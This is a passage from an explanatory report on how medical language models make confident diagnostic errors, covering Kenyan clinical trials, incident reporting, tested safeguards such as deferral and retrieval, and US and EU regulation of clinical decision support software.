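The paper calculates that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. This gap may not mean that clinicians preferred bad advice, because helpful advice about a risky plan required them to change something, while harmful advice often didn't. When the team audited the cases with major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who never read the advice and left the plan alone could therefore count as having followed harmful advice or ignored helpful advice. Even so, endorsing a wrong plan misses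 a chance to correct it and may make the clinician more confident in it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to the same network, reports that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI was a partner in the study.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial. In the trial, 103 clinical officers worked with or without the assistant, and 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the trial found 23% lower odds of failure with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran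 from 45% lower to 8% higher.

These results are compatible with the earlier study. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so fewer errors may barely change outcomes. If errors caused half of the treatment failures in the control group, or about 10 per 1,000 patients, 16% fewer errors would prevent one or two failures per 1,000. The trial could not distinguish an effect that small from no effect, because its estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

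The trial did find better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the assistant with helping her detect a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and judged 918 of its responses definitely or mostly safe and 42 unsafe to some degree. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716. In this setting, clinicians failed to use good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice.

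The trial had 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and an independent review found no causal link to the assistant. Serious events occurred in 14 patients in the group with the assistant and 17 in the group without it. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

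The 2024 review of Kenyan records found 115 potentially harmful recommendations, 67 of which appeared in the notes. Follow-up found that none had injured a patient, so a reporting system that recorded only injuries would have missed all of them. Clinicians used the assistant in 36,670 consultations during those three months. If the rates in the sample applied to all of these consultations, there were about 2,900 potentially harmful recommendations, of which about 1,700 appeared in the notes.

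The sample had no injuries in 67 cases, but the true risk of injury from following such advice could still be as high as 4.4% (the upper 95% limit, from 1 − 0.05^(1/67)). Applied to 1,700 notes, that would mean up to about 75 injured patients.

Reports of errors that injured nobody would fill part of this gap, but someone has to notice the error, connect it to the model and take the time to report it. Confident wrong answers are particularly likely to go unreported, because a doctor who believes one doesn't know there is an error. The number of reports can also rise because more doctors use the model or because a news story leads them to look for mistakes, and it can fall because they stop checking. Calculating how often errors occur requires the total number of errors and the number of times people used the model, and voluntary reports usually provide neither.

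A report can show that an error happened, and sometimes how. One report about "FGC" would be enough reason to warn every clinic that uses the abbreviation, however rare the mistake is. Several similar reports soon after a software update would be a reason to investigate the update.

To estimate how often errors occur, researchers need to review a random sample of consultations, whether or not anyone has complained, as the Kenyan team did. Even then, the count depends on the reviewers. A single evaluator flagged ten of the 37 recommendations that raised major safety concerns in that sample.

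## Tested safeguards and the conditions for diagnostic support

Doctors do not reliably catch a model's mistakes, so researchers have tested safeguards meant to catch them first. A safeguard can raise average accuracy substantially and still miss confident wrong answers, because errors are easiest to detect when the model is uncertain.

### Deferral by sample consistency

A system defers when it passes a case to a person or asks for more information instead of answering. It can use sample consistency to decide when to defer, by running each question several times and passing it on if the answers disagree. Shidara and colleagues found that sample consistency was still informative on mARC-QA, and they recommend building systems that defer to a clinician.

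Checking for disagreement between repeated runs misses errors that a model makes every time. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 hypothetical unusual cases wrong. If it repeats 40 of those errors on every run, the check can find at most the other 10.

Suppose the check also finds 35 of the 45 errors on ordinary cases, and a doctor corrects everything it finds. Nearly half of the errors are then gone, and accuracy rises from 90.5% to 95%. A hospital that looked only at the average would consider the check a success, even though the model is still wrong on 40 of the 100 unusual cases and repeats the same wrong answer when asked about each case again.

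Outside medicine, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common repeated errors are. It tested nine open models of different sizes on trivia and science questions and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 extra runs gave an equivalent wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent ones. A method that detects errors by measuring how much the answers vary had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, roughly chance, and 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. The more informative finding is that these errors did not become rarer with model size, though the models date from 2024 and the trend may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026.

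Models can also abstain on their own, but whether they do depends heavily on how the test is set up. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that offering models an option to abstain changed their uncertainty much more than removing key details from medical questions did. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that training models to abstain improves their results largely by improving their answers, rather than their choice of when to abstain.

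*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes asking for more information from handing the case to a doctor. Giving a model only the choice to answer or abstain can hide this difference. If the record of the woman with calf pain left out her amputation, a question about past operations could settle the case. If the record mentioned it and the model were still unsure, another question would only cause delay, and a doctor should examine her.

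### Challenging a unanimous answer

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, built a check for errors that go undetected when a model's sampled answers all agree. They started with a system that samples eight answers to each question and searches medical texts for evidence when the answers disagree. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed from the start on 746 MedQA questions (59% of the set), and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, the answers agreed from the start only 29% of the time, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

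For each unanimous answer, the model writes search queries meant to contradict it. The system retrieves documents with those queries, and the model answers eight more times with the documents provided. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the originally wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the originally right ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate, with no documents, changed none of the 746 answers. The changes were therefore due to the documents, whereas in the tests with invented facts, a warning alone cut the errors sharply.

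The check still misses most confident errors. At those rates, it would overturn 14 to 27 of the 100 wrong MedQA answers and 21 to 36 of the 646 right ones.

Wang and colleagues combined the check with a measure of whether the eight written explanations support one another, and set a cut-off designed to keep the error rate among the system's answers below a chosen limit. With a limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. At those rates, it would answer about 413 of all 746 questions, with 37 errors, and pass the other 333 to a doctor, including 63 it had wrong. The method does help, since passing on the same number at random would leave about 55 errors among the system's answers.

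The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, though. Answering every unanimous question would have given an error rate of 13.4%, already under the 15% limit. For a 10% limit, the team needed extra questions to set the cut-off, and the system could then answer only 22% of the unanimous ones. The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble those used to set the cut-off, and it covers only their overall error rate. A system could stay within the limit and still be wrong about every patient like the woman with the amputated leg, if such patients are rare.

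### How ECR-Agent works

Chen and colleagues designed ECR-Agent to reduce the fixation that their MedEinst test measures. It takes a language model through a fixed procedure:

1. The model names five likely diagnoses. Separately, it lists the patient's findings without reference to any diagnosis and marks each one as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. The system searches medical databases for evidence that separates the rival diagnoses. The model then judges whether each piece of evidence supports a diagnosis or rules it out, and whether it matches the patient.
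3. For each diagnosis, the model works out which findings the patient ought to have. If one is missing, it rereads the case, and if the finding is still missing, the diagnosis loses points.
4. Each diagnosis receives a score, which is the weighted number of matching findings minus the weighted numbers of conflicting and missing ones. The model makes its final choice from these scores, its first impression and similar past cases.

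The first step addresses details that a model never mentions, and the later ones address details that it mentions and then dismisses.

In the MedEinst case of the young man with chest pain, ECR-Agent changed the diagnosis from a collapsed lung to a clot in the lungs, which is the answer in the key. Its printed reasoning is less convincing. It marked down the collapsed lung because the account mentions no scan that shows one, but the account mentions no scan at all, and doctors would need a scan to confirm a clot too. ECR-Agent also reached the expected answer partly by giving too much weight to the man's past thrombosis, which it treated as ruling out a collapsed lung. A patient with a past thrombosis can still have a collapsed lung.

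Chen and colleagues ran ECR-Agent on the open model Qwen3-32B. They compared it with the same model alone and with MDAgent and DyLAN, two systems in which several copies of a model discuss a case. The middle columns are per 100 pairs:

| System | Original right | Both cases right | Trap rate | Corrected, as a share of originals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5% | 29% |
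| ECR-Agent, reasoning steps only | 55.5 | 19.9 | 38.3% | 36% |
| ECR-Agent, after training | 69.5 | 24.2 | 33.8% | 35% |
| MDAgent | 29.7 | 10.3 | 40.3% | 35% |
| DyLAN | 32.1 | 8.1 | 41.7% | 25% |

ECR-Agent doubled the number of pairs in which both diagnoses were right, mainly because it diagnosed far more of the originals correctly. When it diagnosed an original correctly, it also diagnosed the altered copy correctly 35% of the time, only six percentage points more often than the model alone. The trap rate fell by more than six points because the system sometimes replaced the old diagnosis with a third, wrong one. Even so, the pairs in which it kept the old diagnosis rose from about 17 to 23 in every 100, because it had many more originals right.

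The training also makes the gain harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues trained the full system on 853 cases from DDXPlus, the source of the test cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes. The training and test cases were separate, but they had the same artificial style and underlying disease descriptions. Training raised accuracy on the original cases by 14 points but barely changed the share of corrections. A test on real patients, or on cases from another source, would show how much of the improvement carries over.

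### Models that check one another

Discussion between copies of a model lowered diagnostic accuracy on the MedEinst originals from 40% to about 30% with MDAgent and 32% with DyLAN, and the trap rates hardly improved. Chen and colleagues argue that debate corrects errors only if the participants make different ones. If every copy tends toward the familiar diagnosis, discussion strengthens that consensus.

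Using different models should help more, although they also shared some errors in the genetics and radiology tests. Tan and colleagues saw less overlap: of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on every run, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The models wrote free answers in that test, which allows far more wrong answers than a list of four options, and a stronger model would get many of the questions right anyway.

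Tan and colleagues had the second model read the first model's answer rather than vote, and trained a small program to predict from the second model's internal activity whether the answer was wrong. Adding this program improved the detection of self-consistent errors for all four models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. A hospital could in principle use an open model to check a commercial one this way, because the checker only has to read the commercial model's answer. However, the program needs training on questions with known answers, and the study included no medical cases.

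### Searching medical sources

In retrieval, a system searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model before it answers. Retrieval is among the remedies proposed most often in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Sadat Alavi, 2026), but only five of the 21 publications in that review report experiments. One of the five describes a urology system with retrieval that gave better responses than a model without it in 88.5% of cases. The system also refused to answer a question about "Aadhises", a disease that does not exist. Retrieval is well suited to preventing errors about invented diseases, because a search that finds nothing is a sign that the disease may not be real.

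Retrieval helps less when a model already has the decisive fact but fails to use it. Jamil, Kavak and colleagues (2026) built a Turkish system whose search put a relevant source among its top five results for every test question. But in *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support*, they warn that retrieval alone does not guarantee a sound diagnosis, partly because the model may not use the retrieved evidence properly.

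For the woman with no left calf, a search on calf pain after a long flight would probably return accurate guidance on blood clots, which would support the wrong answer. ECR-Agent and the check by Wang and colleagues use retrieval in a better way for this problem, by searching for evidence that could count against the leading answer, but the measured benefits so far are modest.

### Whether the doctor or the model goes first

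Doctors may find it easier to reject a model's wrong diagnosis if they record their own first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this order in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and six unpublished cases drawn from real patients. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs. Twenty-seven could use the model from the start, while the other 43 first answered with their usual resources and then consulted it.

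The doctors who started with the model scored 85%. Those who went first scored 75% before consulting the model and 82% afterwards. The difference between the groups' final scores could be chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the doctor going first to 7.6 points in favour of the model going first). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that started with the model did 8.9 points better, a statistically significant difference.

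These averages don't support making doctors go first. They also provide little evidence about confident errors, because the model was usually right. It scored 87% or 90% without a doctor (the paper gives both figures), and doctors benefit from following a model that does this well on a set of cases. The trial did not separately analyze the cases where the model was wrong.

The more relevant figures come from the doctors who answered before consulting the model, whose scores on the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The same count is impossible for the other group because no one recorded their unaided opinions. A hospital that had its doctors write down a diagnosis first could therefore monitor how often the model leads them to abandon a correct one, even if the order made no difference to accuracy.

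The order also affected the model. It was instructed to analyse each case independently, but the doctors who went first pasted in their own answers with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matched cases where it had not seen them. When the model has seen the doctor's answer, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. Software could withhold the doctor's answer until the model has given its own, but the trial did not test this.

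The benefit may depend on the tool's design. An earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot found no significant improvement in doctors' scores. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence from such trials as limited and mixed.

### What an undetected error would do

None of these safeguards stops most confident errors, so the acceptable uses depend largely on what happens when one gets through.

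The safest use of a language model is to suggest additions to a differential diagnosis that a doctor has already written. If the model omits a blood clot, the patient is no worse off, unless the doctor is reassured by the omission. A needless suggestion can take up time or lead to a test, and some tests carry risks, so the list of suggestions should be short.

Using the model to check a doctor's plan carries more risk. A false alarm wastes a minute, but the model may also approve a wrong plan, as it did in the Kenyan clinics. The software could limit this harm by flagging possible problems but never approving a plan.

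In triage, a model's answer determines how soon a patient sees anyone. A model that mistakes a clot in the lungs for a pulled muscle might send the patient home, where no doctor could catch the error. Developers can make such a system more cautious, but this leads to more needless visits. Evaluators need to know how many emergencies the system misses, which a figure for overall accuracy can hide. The strong results of o1 on emergency records do not show that it can triage safely, because in that test it named diagnoses and did not rank patients by urgency.

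Patients who get advice without a clinician have the least protection, because they have to spot any error themselves. In the British experiment, people who used a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than people who used their usual sources. Those sources are the fair comparison, since someone who cannot see a doctor will look for advice elsewhere.

### The case for wider use and the case for restriction

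The argument for wider use starts from doctors' own mistakes. Suppose doctors miss 100 of every 1,000 clots and a model misses 60, including 30 confident errors that no check can detect. Excluding the model because of those 30 errors would leave 100 missed clots. If only 30 clots are missed by both the doctor and the model, ordering a scan whenever either suspects a clot would reduce the missed clots to 30, though it would also lead to more unnecessary scans.

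Those numbers are invented, but real results suggest the same conclusion. o1 outperformed physicians on the Boston emergency records, and clinicians in Kenya ignored a lot of good advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with the model did not outscore the model alone, so requiring a doctor's approval may add less accuracy than people expect.

The argument for restriction is that most of these comparisons use written cases, in which someone has already gathered the facts. A model that does better on average can still make confident errors that a doctor would not, and repeat them in every hospital that uses it. The randomised trial in Kenya, which did follow real patients, found no clear improvement in their health.

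The arguments for using these models and for restricting them are both sound, but they apply most strongly to different uses. The evidence of benefit is best where a doctor has already formed an opinion and the model adds to it, and keeping models out of that role means more missed diagnoses. The case for restriction is strongest in triage and unsupervised advice, where errors may go unnoticed and there is little evidence of benefit. Where patients have no access to a doctor, it is fair to compare the model with the care they would otherwise get, and a model with known faults might still be an improvement.

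### What American and European rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless a legal exception applies. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the exception for software that supports professionals. The guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version from earlier that month. It is not binding, but the four criteria it interprets come from a statute, and software must meet all of them to escape regulation as a device:

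- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

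A program that reads a doctor's notes about calf pain and lists possible causes, with reasons for each, could therefore fall outside device regulation. If it also interpreted an ultrasound scan, it would be a device. The exception does not cover software that advises patients directly, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products.

Of the exception's four criteria, the fourth comes closest to addressing confident errors. It concerns what the software is intended to let a doctor review. None of the four sets a maximum error rate or requires evidence that doctors notice wrong answers. A fluent explanation with real sources might satisfy the fourth criterion and still persuade a doctor of the wrong diagnosis.

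The FDA will also ease enforcement for certain software products that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to National Law Review (2026). The FDA's slides limit this to functions that provide "one clinically appropriate output". That condition matters because a single answer gives the doctor no alternatives to compare. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that many existing policies remain, and that software for time-critical decisions still counts as a device.

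The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include risk management, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy requirements and a conformity assessment before sale, according to a summary by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

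According to the law firm CMS, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The AI Act's list of stand-alone systems includes emergency patient triage, so the earlier date applies there. Existing medical device law still applies in the meantime. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the final duties for some products may be narrower than the Act's text suggests.
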